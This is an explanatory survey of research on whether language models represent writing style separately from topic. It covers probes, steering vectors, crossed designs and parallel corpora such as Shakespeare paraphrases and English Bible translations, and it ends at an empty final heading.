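# Whether language models encode writing style separately from topic

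## What would it mean for a model to encode style apart from topic?

Writing style is how a text expresses its message, as opposed to the message itself. *Shakespearizing Modern Language Using Copy-Enriched Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2017) pairs a line from *Romeo and Juliet*, "Was that my father that went hence so fast?", with a study guide's version for present-day students, "was that my father who left here in such a hurry?" The study guide replaces "that went hence" with "who left here" and "so fast" with "in such a hurry". In both versions, Romeo asks whether the man who left in haste was his father. Even a close paraphrase like this one shifts the meaning a little, though, because a man can walk fast without being in a hurry.

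A language model, a program that learns to predict text, turns either line into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who study the internals of these models want to know whether the activations encode the first line's Shakespearean style separately from its topic. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as style, which activations they examine, and what "encode" means.

### Style, register, genre, topic and content

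Linguists have never agreed on one definition of style. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) give people who build language technology a working definition of a style as distinctive patterns in the language of an object of study, such as an author, a social group or a historical period. The patterns may be in a text's vocabulary, grammar, spelling or how its parts connect. They may correlate with meaning but should not mainly reflect it. Style in this sense is relative. For example, most readers can easily tell that "How are you?" is more formal than "What's up?", but would find it harder to say whether "How are you?" is formal on its own.

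A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as a courtroom speech or a chat between friends. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) takes this definition from the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad. A genre is a group of texts with a similar audience and purpose, such as novels, poems or technical manuals. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, distinguish register from genre in roughly this way, but acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a boundary. The same register can also appear in different genres, as a formal register does in academic prose and sonnets.

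Most writers have personal habits of language, which linguists call an idiolect. These habits can reveal who wrote a text, but so can the writer's favourite subjects. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) therefore warn, in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, that a program can recognise an author without having learned anything about the author's style.

Topic is the broad subject of a text, such as war or marriage. Content is the much narrower matter of what the text says about that subject. "My father left in a hurry" and "My father never hurries" share a topic but contradict each other. An experiment that only holds topic fixed therefore leaves content free to vary, whereas a faithful paraphrase keeps both the same.

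Two French books come close to varying style and topic one at a time. In *Exercices de style*, Raymond Queneau tells one story, a brief quarrel between bus passengers, in 99 different styles. In *Nouvelles en trois lignes*, Félix Fénéon reports on crime, politics and nature in a single ironic voice. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) builds a test collection from both. If a model's activations record style apart from topic, some feature of them should stay stable across Fénéon's news items and change between Queneau's versions, and another should do the opposite.

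### Where the line blurs

In most writing, unlike Queneau's, style and topic are correlated, and no definition of style will remove that correlation. A sonnet can be about anything, but poets have used the form especially often for love and the passing of time, so a program that sorts sonnets from other verse may be detecting those subjects rather than the form. Style also varies with topic in conversation. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of a person who talks more casually about American football than about ballroom dance.

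Single words can also carry both style and content. *Text Style Transfer* (2024) points out that some methods for rewriting text in a new style assume that each word carries only one or the other. "Thou" fits this assumption fairly well. Replacing it with "you" keeps the message but loses some familiarity, since Early Modern English had both words and used "thou" informally. But "sword" marks a text as old, because characters in modern prose seldom draw one, and also names an object in the story, so a modern paraphrase of a duel has to keep it.

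One rough way to separate style from topic is to hide the content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs) and keep the function words, such as pronouns and prepositions. Wang and colleagues use this method but treat the split as a rule of thumb. For example, "happily" and "instead" are both adverbs, but only "happily" tells a reader much about the subject. The researchers know of no way to remove all of a document's content while keeping its style, and they doubt that one exists.

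Sentiment is a worse case, mostly because much work in machine learning mislabels a change from positive to negative as a change of "style". The instructions for models in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (2024) include an example in which a man who "patiently waited" for a woman's answer becomes a man who "hung up on her", which is a different event. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov object in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?* (2018) that "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy" have the same style and opposite messages. They propose that something counts as a style only if any meaning can be expressed in it.

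Formality more or less passes that test, but sentiment fails it because, irony aside, a sentence saying that candy is awful can't be made positive without changing what it reports. Shakespearean English would also fail in some cases, since it has no word for a telephone. The test is still useful, and it implies that a finding about sentiment is weak evidence about style.

### How a transformer turns text into activations

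Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *What's in a prompt?* (Sarfati, Moller and colleagues, 2025) studies literary style using Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

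No layer builds the vector afresh. Each one computes an update and adds it to what was there:

h_next = h + a + m

The vector h is the token's state as it enters the layer. The term a comes from attention, and m comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The running total of these terms is the residual stream. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. One head may carry information from the previous word while another carries it from the start of the sentence. Before the first layer, the vector at "fast" in Romeo's question represents only that word. Some layers later, it can also carry information from "hence" and "father".

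In models that generate text, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Sarfati and colleagues read the last token's vector because it is the only one that can reflect the whole passage. But the model also uses that vector to predict the next token, so much of it may concern the coming word, and a passage that stops at a comma will give a different vector from one that stops at a noun.

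Averaging over all the tokens evens this out, but the average includes early tokens that had almost no context. Before the first attention layer, the average contains little more information than word counts, so a classifier that detects Shakespeare from it may be relying only on words like "thou" and "hath". Results from averaged vectors and last-token vectors are not interchangeable, and both should be reported with the layer they came from.

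Text encoders are usually transformers too, but they turn a whole text into one vector, called an embedding, which people use to compare texts. What an embedding keeps depends on how the encoder was trained. Developers train search encoders to place texts with similar meanings close together, so encoding style is of little use. They train authorship encoders to place texts by the same writer close together. A generative model uses its activations to predict the next word, and encoding some style helps it do so, because after "thou" the likely verb is "art" or "hast", not "are".

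Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared 40 models on *STEB*, a benchmark of style tasks. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading encoders for meaning, scored 34.7 out of 100. Weighted counts of short sequences of words and characters scored 41.5, and the best encoders for style scored about 51. A generative model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, scored 36.6 on its last-token vectors. Those vectors may still encode style, because many of the tasks compare whole vectors by the angle between them, and style may be a small part of a vector. In one part of the benchmark, a simple classifier used Qwen3.5-4B-Base's vectors to place texts in one of five equal bands for various linguistic features. It was right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

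### Directions in activation space

Most attempts to find style in activations lean on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a property of a text as a direction in the space of its activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it by treating an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present: one vector might stand for "archaic", another for "father". To find how far an activation h lies along a direction v, one projects it:

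s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The product h · v is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A common way to get a candidate v for Shakespearean style is to subtract the average activation of modern texts from that of Shakespearean ones. The difference is called a style direction.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that a feature can occupy a plane and still be linear. This would allow for circles, but it means that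 one direction may not be enough to represent a feature. The weak version has plenty of support, but evidence that one feature is a direction doesn't guarantee that another is, so researchers have to test style itself.

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. The definition can matter a great deal. In one study they describe, researchers examined a small model trained on records of Othello games. Classifiers used to distinguish white pieces from black in the model's activations were right 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers used "my" pieces and "your" pieces as the categories instead, accuracy rose to 99%. "Shakespearean" and "modern" could likewise be categories that researchers use but the model does not.

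### Readable, separable, used

In the weakest sense, "the model encodes style" means that style is readable, so a classifier can recover it from the model's activations on texts the classifier wasn't trained on. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which learns a list of weights w and an offset b, and labels a text with activations h by whether w · h + b is above zero. A probe can pass this test by detecting topic instead of style. Suppose that every Shakespearean text in a collection is about battles and every modern one is about weddings. A probe that detects only battles would then label every text's style correctly.

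A model encodes style separately from topic if the same probe can detect style across subjects, and if the style score can change while the representation of content stays roughly the same. A probe trained to detect style in speeches about war should still work on speeches about marriage. Romeo's question and its paraphrase should get different style scores, while whatever in the activations represents the father and his departure should stay roughly the same. Testing this requires texts in which style and subject vary independently, or a parallel corpus with the same content in two styles.

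A probe can predict style from a model's activations even when the model doesn't encode style separately from topic. Suppose each activation is just two numbers, and a modern text about a wedding sits at (0, 0). Shakespearean style adds (1, 0), and so does war as a topic. If a collection contains only modern wedding texts and Shakespearean war speeches, the speeches sit at (2, 0), and a probe can tell the two groups apart without error. But a modern war report and a Shakespearean wedding text both sit at (1, 0), so no classifier could tell them apart from their activations.

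If war adds (1, 1) instead, the modern war report moves to (1, 1), the Shakespearean war speech moves to (2, 1), and the Shakespearean wedding stays at (1, 0). Projecting onto the style direction (1, 0) still gives the war report and the Shakespearean wedding the same score. However, a probe with weights (1, −1) gives 0 to both modern texts and 1 to both Shakespearean ones, so style is separable from topic this time, but only with the right readout. Yao and colleagues make the general point that a difference between averages and a set of probe weights are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

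A model can be sensitive to linguistic features and still match texts by topic rather than style. In *STEB*, the encoder RoBERTa-base scored 78 out of 100 for sensitivity to linguistic features. On other tasks in the benchmark, which involve choosing the text that matches in style over a decoy that matches only in topic, it was right about 10% of the time. The comparison used whole vectors, so a well-chosen readout might have done better.

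The strongest claim is that the model uses style, meaning that changing style in the activations changes what the model does. A researcher can test this by subtracting the part of h that lies along v and checking whether "are" becomes more likely than "art" after "thou", or by adding v while the model generates text, which is called steering. Even a perfectly separable style might fail these tests, because a researcher's probe can combine the 2,048 numbers in any way that works, and later layers may not combine them in the same way. If the weights of every later layer cancel out v, adding or removing v doesn't change the predictions, apart from any effect of a rescaling step that transformers apply. Unused traces of style could remain simply because archaic words start out with their own vectors.

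A change in the output also doesn't show that a model encodes style apart from topic. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it, and the best-known proof connecting the two claims covers only a model's final layer. A large enough push along some direction may produce "thou" and "hath" even if that direction does little when the model reads Shakespeare. The direction may also affect topic. In the toy case where style and war share a direction, removing that direction could well change what the model writes, but it would remove the war along with the archaic English.

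## How can style be varied while the subject stays the same?

Style and topic are correlated in most real collections of text, though rarely as strongly as in the imaginary collection whose Shakespearean texts were all about battles and whose modern texts were all about weddings. Writers choose a style partly to suit their subject, and a dataset's formal English may come from court rulings while its informal English comes from chat about video games.

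Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, ran into this problem with restaurant reviews. They subtracted the average activation of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on negative reviews from its average on positive ones, then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered questions. When they asked what a typical family's day was like in 1980, the model described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and varied dinners. Sentiment isn't really a style, but a style label could pick up subject matter in the same way. Subtraction removes only what the two groups share, and food may have remained because happy customers write more about the food and unhappy ones more about the service.

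### The crossed design

Experimenters in many fields avoid this kind of confusion by crossing their variables, which here means collecting every style with every topic. Two styles and two topics make four groups of texts, preferably of equal size. The average activation of each group is then a sum of four terms:

h(style, topic) = mean + style effect + topic effect + interaction

The mean is the average over all four groups. The style effect is the average for one style minus that mean, and the topic effect is the average for one topic minus that mean. The interaction is whatever remains, so it is zero if changing the style moves the activations in the same way for every topic.

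Suppose that each activation is just two numbers, and that the groups have these averages:

| | War | Love |
|---|---|---|
| Modern | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Shakespearean | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |

The overall mean is (1, 1.5). The two Shakespearean groups average (2, 1.5), so the Shakespearean style effect is (1, 0). By the same reasoning, the effect of love as a topic is (0, 1.5). The mean and the two effects add up to (2, 3) for Shakespearean texts about love, which is that group's actual average, so there is no interaction. Going from modern to Shakespearean adds (2, 0) whether the text is about war or love.

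A researcher who had only the modern love texts and the Shakespearean war texts would get (2, −3) as the difference between the styles. Adding that to a modern text about love gives (2, 0), which is a Shakespearean text about war. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between this difference and the true style shift is only 0.55.

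Having all four groups doesn't fully solve the problem if their sizes are very unequal. If nine in ten Shakespearean texts are about war and nine in ten modern ones are about love, subtracting one style's average from the other's gives (2, −2.4), which is nearly as bad. But the researcher can now compute the shift within each topic and average the two results, which gives (2, 0) again. The minimum requirement is therefore that no group is empty. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, a study of which changes to a text would affect how people respond to it, Wibisono and Wang (2026) similarly assume that any content can in principle occur with any style. They note that if all positive reviews were about food and all negative ones about drinks, separating sentiment from topic might be impossible.

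If the Shakespearean love texts were at (1, 4) instead of (2, 3), the style shift would still be (2, 0) for war but would be (1, 1) for love. The two shifts would be 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71, so the effect of style would depend on the topic. This could easily happen in real text if, for example, Shakespearean writing about love differs from its modern equivalent mainly in its imagery, and Shakespearean writing about war mainly in its oaths and forms of address. A single style direction, the average shift of (1.5, 0.5), would then only approximate the shift for each topic. Adding it to the modern war texts would give (1.5, 0.5) rather than (2, 0), and adding it to the modern love texts would give (1.5, 3.5) rather than (1, 4).

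A probe can still detect style in this example regardless of topic, because the first number is 0 for both modern groups and at least 1 for both Shakespearean ones. But the probe's threshold depends on the texts it is trained on. A probe trained only on the war texts would probably have a threshold of 1, halfway between 0 and 2, which is exactly where the Shakespearean love texts fall. Training a probe on some topics and testing it on others is a good way to find interactions like this, and it is only possible if the styles and topics are crossed.

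### Shakespeare and his translators

Even when every topic appears in every style, the texts can still differ in what they say about the topic. A parallel corpus avoids this by including each passage in every style, much as Queneau retold the same bus story in many styles. Subtracting the activation for a modern line from the activation for its Shakespearean original should then remove the content and leave only the style shift, including any interaction between style and content. Averaging over thousands of lines also smooths out accidents of individual translations, but anything the translator did consistently remains in the style direction along with the archaic English.

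In *Paraphrasing for Style*, Xu, Ritter and colleagues (2012) built the Shakespeare corpus that researchers still use. They collected modern versions of 17 plays from the study-guide publisher SparkNotes, and second versions of eight of them from a similar site, eNotes. A program then matched the modern sentences to the originals, keeping 21,079 of 31,718 pairs from SparkNotes and 10,365 of 13,640 from eNotes. The program was probably more likely to drop lines that the translators had split, merged or rendered loosely, so the corpus may make Shakespeare look somewhat easier to paraphrase than he is.

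Jhamtani and colleagues divided the SparkNotes pairs by play, with 18,395 pairs for training, 1,218 from *Twelfth Night* for validation and 1,462 from *Romeo and Juliet* for testing. Dividing by play prevents a program from doing well on the test by memorising the characters and plots of the training plays.

The modern side depends a lot on who wrote it. Xu and colleagues compared both translations with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The eNotes version scored 52.30 and the SparkNotes version 24.67. The researchers concentrated on SparkNotes because they wanted larger changes of style, but a looser translation can also change the content more. Two SparkNotes paraphrases from *Romeo and Juliet* would teach a student roughly the right thing but still change the meaning. Juliet tells her window to "let day in and life out", whereas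 SparkNotes describes the window as doing so, which turns a command into a statement. The Prince says that mercy murders when it pardons killers, and SparkNotes replaces this metaphor with the claim that pardoning killers causes more murders.

The two sides of the training pairs also differ consistently in ways that have little to do with Early Modern English. Shakespeare's sentences average 11.81 words and the modern ones 10.91. Jhamtani and colleagues point out that the two sides also have different purposes, since one is dialogue for the stage and the other is a simplified explanation for high-school students. A direction computed from these pairs may therefore partly separate drama from explanation. Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. A better check would use the eight plays that have two modern versions. If the shift from SparkNotes to Shakespeare looks much like the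 shift from SparkNotes to eNotes, it reflects the style of SparkNotes more than Shakespeare's.

The Shakespearean side has about 12,400 distinct words and the modern side about 10,000, but they share only about 6,300. Because roughly half of the Shakespearean vocabulary never appears on the modern side, a classifier can often identify the style from a single word. Those words are part of the style, but a classifier that relies on them may have learned nothing about Shakespeare's syntax.

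### How much content do the styles need to share?

In *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible*, Carlson, Riddell and Rockmore (2017) note that the Shakespeare corpus contains only two styles, or three if each modern source counts as one. English Bibles offer many more versions of the same content. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used these Bibles to measure how much a style classifier relies on content when it can.

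They took seven translations and cut each into passages of five verses. Five translations were for training and testing classifiers, and the other two were for a separate check. The researchers then varied how much content the styles shared, which they define as:

overlap = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

S is the style of a text, meaning which translation it comes from, and C is its content, meaning which passage it is. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the style before the passage is known, which is 1 bit for two equally common styles. The mutual information I(C;S) is the number of bits by which knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. The overlap is 0 if each passage appears in only one translation, because the passage then determines the style, and 1 if every passage appears in both, because the passage then gives no information about the style.

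For example, suppose there are 100 passages and two styles, and the target overlap is 0.4. Each style gets 50 passages, 20 shared with the other style and 30 of its own, which makes 100 texts and leaves 20 passages unused. Knowing the passage leaves one bit of uncertainty about style for the 40 texts based on shared passages and none for the other 60, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 bits. Content therefore provides 0.6 bits of information about style, and the overlap is 1 − 0.6/1 = 0.4. A program given only a list of which passages went with which style could label 80 of the 100 texts correctly on average, by looking up the 60 exclusive ones and guessing on the rest.

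Liu and colleagues test their classifiers on passages that were not in the training data, so memorising passages wouldn't help. But they assign the exclusive passages to translations in sequence. If the passages are in biblical order, one translation gets the earlier books and the other gets the later ones. A classifier could then learn to associate the patriarchs with one translation and the apostles with the other, which would also work on new passages. This would be much closer to the usual confusion of style with topic than the formula suggests.

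The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a text encoder, with a small network on top that outputs the style. Training adjusted all of its weights. For two styles, the American Standard Version and the Darby translation, it reached these accuracies:

| Overlap in training | Accuracy at the same overlap | Accuracy with fully shared content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
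| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained with no shared content scored best on data like its own but learned almost nothing about style. When both translations contained the same passages, it did only slightly better than chance. The classifier trained on fully shared content scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap. On fully shared content, a classifier trained at an overlap of 0.8 did about as well as one trained at 1.0, so a corpus may not have to be perfectly parallel to be useful.

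The collapse was less complete with more translations. With five, the accuracy of a classifier trained on no shared content fell from 96.0% to 52.1%. Guessing would give only 20%, so the classifier must have learned some style. One likely reason is that the larger set includes the World English Bible, whose modern English is easier to tell from the others. The American Standard and Darby versions are both from around 1900 and fairly similar. Liu and colleagues also left out highly archaic translations because a classifier could recognise them too easily. Shakespeare and SparkNotes differ much more than any of these Bibles, so a classifier might learn some style from them even if the topics were badly mixed up. It could still use topic as well, and we couldn't tell how much from its accuracy on similar data.

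Liu and colleagues then checked whether the classifiers still represented content. They froze each classifier and took the vector of 256 numbers it computes just before choosing a label. For a pair of translations, they trained two linear maps that bring the vectors for the same passage close together and push those for different passages apart. They took a passage in one translation and tried to find its counterpart in the other. This worked more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained with no overlap, and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap. The trend was the same for the two Bibles the classifiers had never seen.

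The loss of content was gradual. All of the classifiers represented it well at the start of training, as expected from an encoder already trained on English. By the twentieth pass through the data, retrieval was below 20% for the full-overlap classifier and still above 80% for the one with no overlap. However, standard measures of the vectors' overall shape hardly changed with overlap. In the two-style case, more than 94% of the variance lay along a single direction at every level of overlap, so the content must have been in the small remainder.

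This experiment is better evidence about how to test for style than about whether ordinary language models encode it separately. Training changed the whole encoder for one task, and the encoder dropped content when content no longer helped with that task. A linear probe can't make a frozen model drop content, but its weights are fitted to predict the label, so it can also rely on content and should also be tested on shared content. The exact numbers come from one encoder and one book. The overlap measure also counts any two different passages as entirely different content, although the Gospels, for example, often repeat the same story.

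### Pairs written by language models

Most styles lack a long history of translations to draw on, so researchers increasingly ask language models to write the second version. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) includes prompts for this. One is for making vivid writing plain and plain writing vivid. Another is for reversing a text's structure, so that a long, digressive text becomes concise and a brief one becomes expansive. The model is allowed to change the sentence length, paragraph breaks and order of ideas, but not the meaning. This method takes little effort and works for nearly any style one can describe, but it also creates differences between the two versions that the style label doesn't cover.

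When a language model rewrites human text in a new style, the two versions differ in authorship as well as style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined rewrites of short personal narratives by three language models, using measures such as word length and the variety of short character sequences. The human originals varied widely on these measures, while the rewrites from all three models clustered together. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also found differences in scientific writing, where model-modified text had longer words, more commas and fewer brackets. A "formal" direction computed from human originals and machine rewrites could therefore largely reflect machine authorship rather than formality.

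Reversing each text's style, as the prompts above do, may help a little. If a collection has as many vivid originals as plain ones, both styles will include a mixture of human and machine writing. But if an author always writes vividly, every vivid text will be human-written and every plain one will be the model's. A more reliable solution is to have the same model write both versions, so that its habits cancel out in the subtraction. However, both versions then reflect that model's idea of the style. For example, a direction computed from machine-written imitations of Shakespeare might capture little more than words like "thee" and "forsooth".

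Length is harder to correct because models shorten some texts and lengthen others. *CLEAR* (2025) compared several models that rewrote arguments. On average, the rewrites were about 5 to 37% shorter than the originals in most collections, but about 40% longer in a collection of very short texts. A researcher would therefore have to match or discard pairs by length rather than assume that rewrites are always shorter.

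A paraphrase may also fail to preserve all of the original meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They measured the changes with an encoder trained to compare meanings. The students' revisions made small shifts in various directions, while the models' revisions made large shifts, mostly in one direction, into a region of the encoder's space that contained no human essays. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. In one such case, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" from a student's statement that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, and added a point about production costs.

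A careful researcher who prompts for style pairs would probably get a smaller shift in meaning than this. The models could see the experts' feedback, which often concerned the argument itself and may have encouraged them to change more than the grammar. An encoder for meaning also picks up some style, so part of the measured shift may be a change of wording. All three models were also small, not their developers' best. Still, asking a model to leave the meaning alone doesn't guarantee that it will, so researchers who use such pairs need to check them.

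Wibisono and Wang's experiment with news headlines shows how these problems can spoil an attempt to separate style from content. They collected 20,000 headlines and asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to rewrite each one twice, once changing only the style and once changing only the content. They then trained a system to split a headline's embedding into a content vector and a style vector. Training pushed headlines with the same content towards the same content vector, and headlines with the same style towards the same style vector. The two vectors together also had to be enough to rebuild the original embedding.

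The first requirement is meant to keep style out of the content vector, the second to keep content out of the style vector, and the last to stop the system from discarding information. Wibisono and Wang prove that if style and content are independent and the system meets all three requirements perfectly, it separates the two perfectly. But the proof assumes that the pairs actually share a style or a content. If they share only grammar, the system will isolate grammar as the "style".

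For the same-style rewrites, the researchers prompted Llama to keep the headline's grammatical structure, change the subject to university life and avoid reusing any nouns, verbs or adjectives. The system rebuilt the original embeddings well, but its style vector mostly captured grammatical structure. It didn't preserve content very well either. When the researchers combined the content of a headline about West Australians boasting of their abundant lettuce with the style of one about Vietnam lifting travel restrictions, they got "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians."

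Wibisono and Wang blame the prompt's narrow definition of style, which is probably the main cause, but their examples suggest that the same-content rewrites also had problems. One original says that Whoopi Goldberg told "racist fantasy fans" to get a job, which presumably means fantasy fans who are racist. Llama turned them into fans of racist fantasy. In all three examples they print, the original capitalises only the first word and names, while Llama's same-content version capitalises nearly every word, so a classifier could tell them apart by capitalisation alone.

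The same general approach worked when the researchers controlled every word. They generated sentences such as "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless", choosing at random between food and drink and, independently, between positive and negative adjectives. This is a fully crossed design, though its "style" is really sentiment. A classifier using the resulting style vector could tell positive from negative every time, but could tell food from drink with only 52% accuracy, little better than chance. Two existing style encoders retained much more of the content, since classifiers could tell food from drink in their embeddings with 96% and 97% accuracy. Both encoders were trained with methods meant to keep content out. As Rivera Soto and colleagues describe them, one learned from pairs of texts by the same author on different topics, and the other from synthetic examples designed to separate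 style from topic.

The results of a third experiment, on restaurant reviews, fell between those of the first two. This time Llama wrote both the originals and the rewrites. The system usually kept the restaurant, the dish and the reviewer's opinion when it changed the style. In one exception, Wibisono and Wang combined a complaint about awful pad thai with the style of an enthusiastic review of dumplings, and the result was "Panda's Palace serves incredible Pad Thai that tastes amazing." The restaurant and the dish are right, but the opinion came from the dumpling review.

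## Can Shakespearean English be read from activations, and is it more than vocabulary?

A simple classifier can usually tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence is Shakespeare's or a modern paraphrase. It is much less clear whether the classifier relies on anything besides words like "thou" and "hath", because the study that showed this doesn't report how well a classifier could do from the words alone.

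### How to train and score a probe

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs each labelled sentence through the model and saves one vector per sentence from one layer, either the last token's or an average over all the tokens. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training changes only the probe's weights w and offset b, which turn an activation h into a probability that the sentence is Shakespearean:

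p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A score w · h + b of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that a sentence is Shakespearean, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The loss for each training sentence is −log of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label, so a Shakespearean sentence has a loss of 0.13 at a score of 2 and 2.13 at a score of −2. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss. Researchers often add a penalty on the squared length of w to discourage extreme weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this method on last-token vectors and tunes the strength of the penalty on separate data.

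The extra penalty matters because the vectors are so long. Each Alpaca-7B vector has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can almost always separate a thousand training sentences without error, even if the labels are random. Only the probe's score on held-out sentences therefore counts.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random Shakespearean sentence above a random modern one. Suppose three held-out Shakespearean sentences score 2.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and three modern ones score 0.4, −0.8 and −1.5. The Shakespearean sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

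AUC depends only on the ranking, so it can hide a badly placed threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests and tested them on requests from a different collection. The AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84, but at its default threshold a probe would have blocked roughly a third of the harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Similarly, in the imaginary example where the Shakespearean love texts fell exactly on a threshold learned from war texts, the AUC on the love texts would be a perfect 1 if every text sat at its group's average.

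Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and compare the AUCs. If they choose the best layer using the test data and report only that layer, its AUC will be somewhat too high, because the highest of 33 noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which probes for facts about places and historical figures, avoids this by choosing the layer on validation data or fixing it in advance.

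### What the probes found

Konen and colleagues trained probes to distinguish Shakespeare's lines from their SparkNotes paraphrases using Alpaca-7B's activations, and the best AUC was 0.96. If the scores for each style follow bell curves of the same width, this corresponds to about 89% accuracy at the best threshold. Layers 18 to 20, just past the middle of the model, all had high AUCs. Across their datasets, probes on three layers or all layers did only slightly better than probes on one, so the layers probably hold much the same information about style.

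They also probed vectors trained to reproduce specific lines. For each of several hundred short lines, they adjusted a random vector until adding it to a layer made the model write that exact line from an empty prompt. This took 150 hours for the Shakespeare corpus, even with lines limited to 50 characters, and yielded 491 usable vectors per layer. Probes on these vectors reached an AUC of at most 0.80.

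The fair comparison is with the activations for the same 491 lines. Konen and colleagues give 0.96 for these, but they also give 0.96 for a probe on the activations of about 17,000 sentences. Either both probes did equally well or one of the figures is a mistake. The choice of sample could matter, as it did in their experiment with Reddit comments. Probes that sorted comments into six emotions had an average AUC of about 0.90 with all the activations, but only 0.74 on the 89 comments for which trained vectors existed. The trained vectors for those 89 comments scored higher, at 0.82, which the researchers think may be due to chance in such a small sample.

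Sentiment was easier to read than Shakespearean style. On restaurant reviews, the AUC was at least 0.97 from the third layer onwards and reached 0.99. Konen and colleagues conclude that original and modern Shakespeare are harder to tell apart, which is true of their data but may not be good evidence about the model. A probe can use any difference in subject matter between positive and negative reviews, but Shakespeare's lines are paired with paraphrases on the same subject. Some of his lines also have little style to detect. A short line such as "Good night" may well be the same in both versions, and no probe can do better than chance on identical sentences.

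The high AUC for sentiment by layer three also suggests that the probe relied largely on single words such as "delicious" and "rude", since three layers give the model little chance to combine words. The Shakespeare probe may also have relied largely on single words, but the researchers don't report its AUCs for early layers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, probed for the styles of individual people in Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta. They took users' tweets and academic paper titles from a benchmark and had GPT-3.5 respond to the same inputs, calling its responses "style-agnostic". They used a separate probe for each user to distinguish that user's texts from GPT-3.5's. The AUC, averaged over users, was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. The researchers conclude that Llama encodes each user's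 style throughout its layers.

Matching the inputs is a strength because it keeps the two sets of texts on roughly the same topics. But every positive example is human-written and every negative one is machine-written, so a probe could score well by detecting GPT-3.5's habits rather than anything particular to the user. For the academic titles, the AUC was close to 0.98 at every layer, including the earliest. This hints at a simple surface difference, for example if only one set of titles ended with a full stop or a quotation mark.

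One could test this by applying one user's probe to another user's tweets. If the probe separates those tweets from GPT-3.5's just as well, it is detecting human authorship. It would be better still to train probes to tell one user from others who write about similar subjects, since all the texts would then be human. Using several language models would help less. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to grade the urgency of cancer patients' questions, using one family of models to write training examples and another to select the test questions. This protects against the quirks of one family but not against patterns that all language models share.

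Zhang and colleagues give one example of what a user's style direction contains. They computed it for a user who writes headlines about child safety, then looked for the tokens in the user's old headlines that matched it most closely. The top five were a colon, "ips" (from "Tips"), "for", "What" and "Need". These come from phrases like "Tips for the Screening Process" and "What Parents Need to Know", so the direction does seem to reflect a habit of phrasing, though the habit is as typical of advice columns in general as of this user. The direction also doesn't just track the subject. The article at hand was about keeping teenagers safe online, but the headline that matched the direction best was about hiring a nanny, and a search encoder ranked that headline only 16th for relevance to the article.

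### How far could a word-spotter get?

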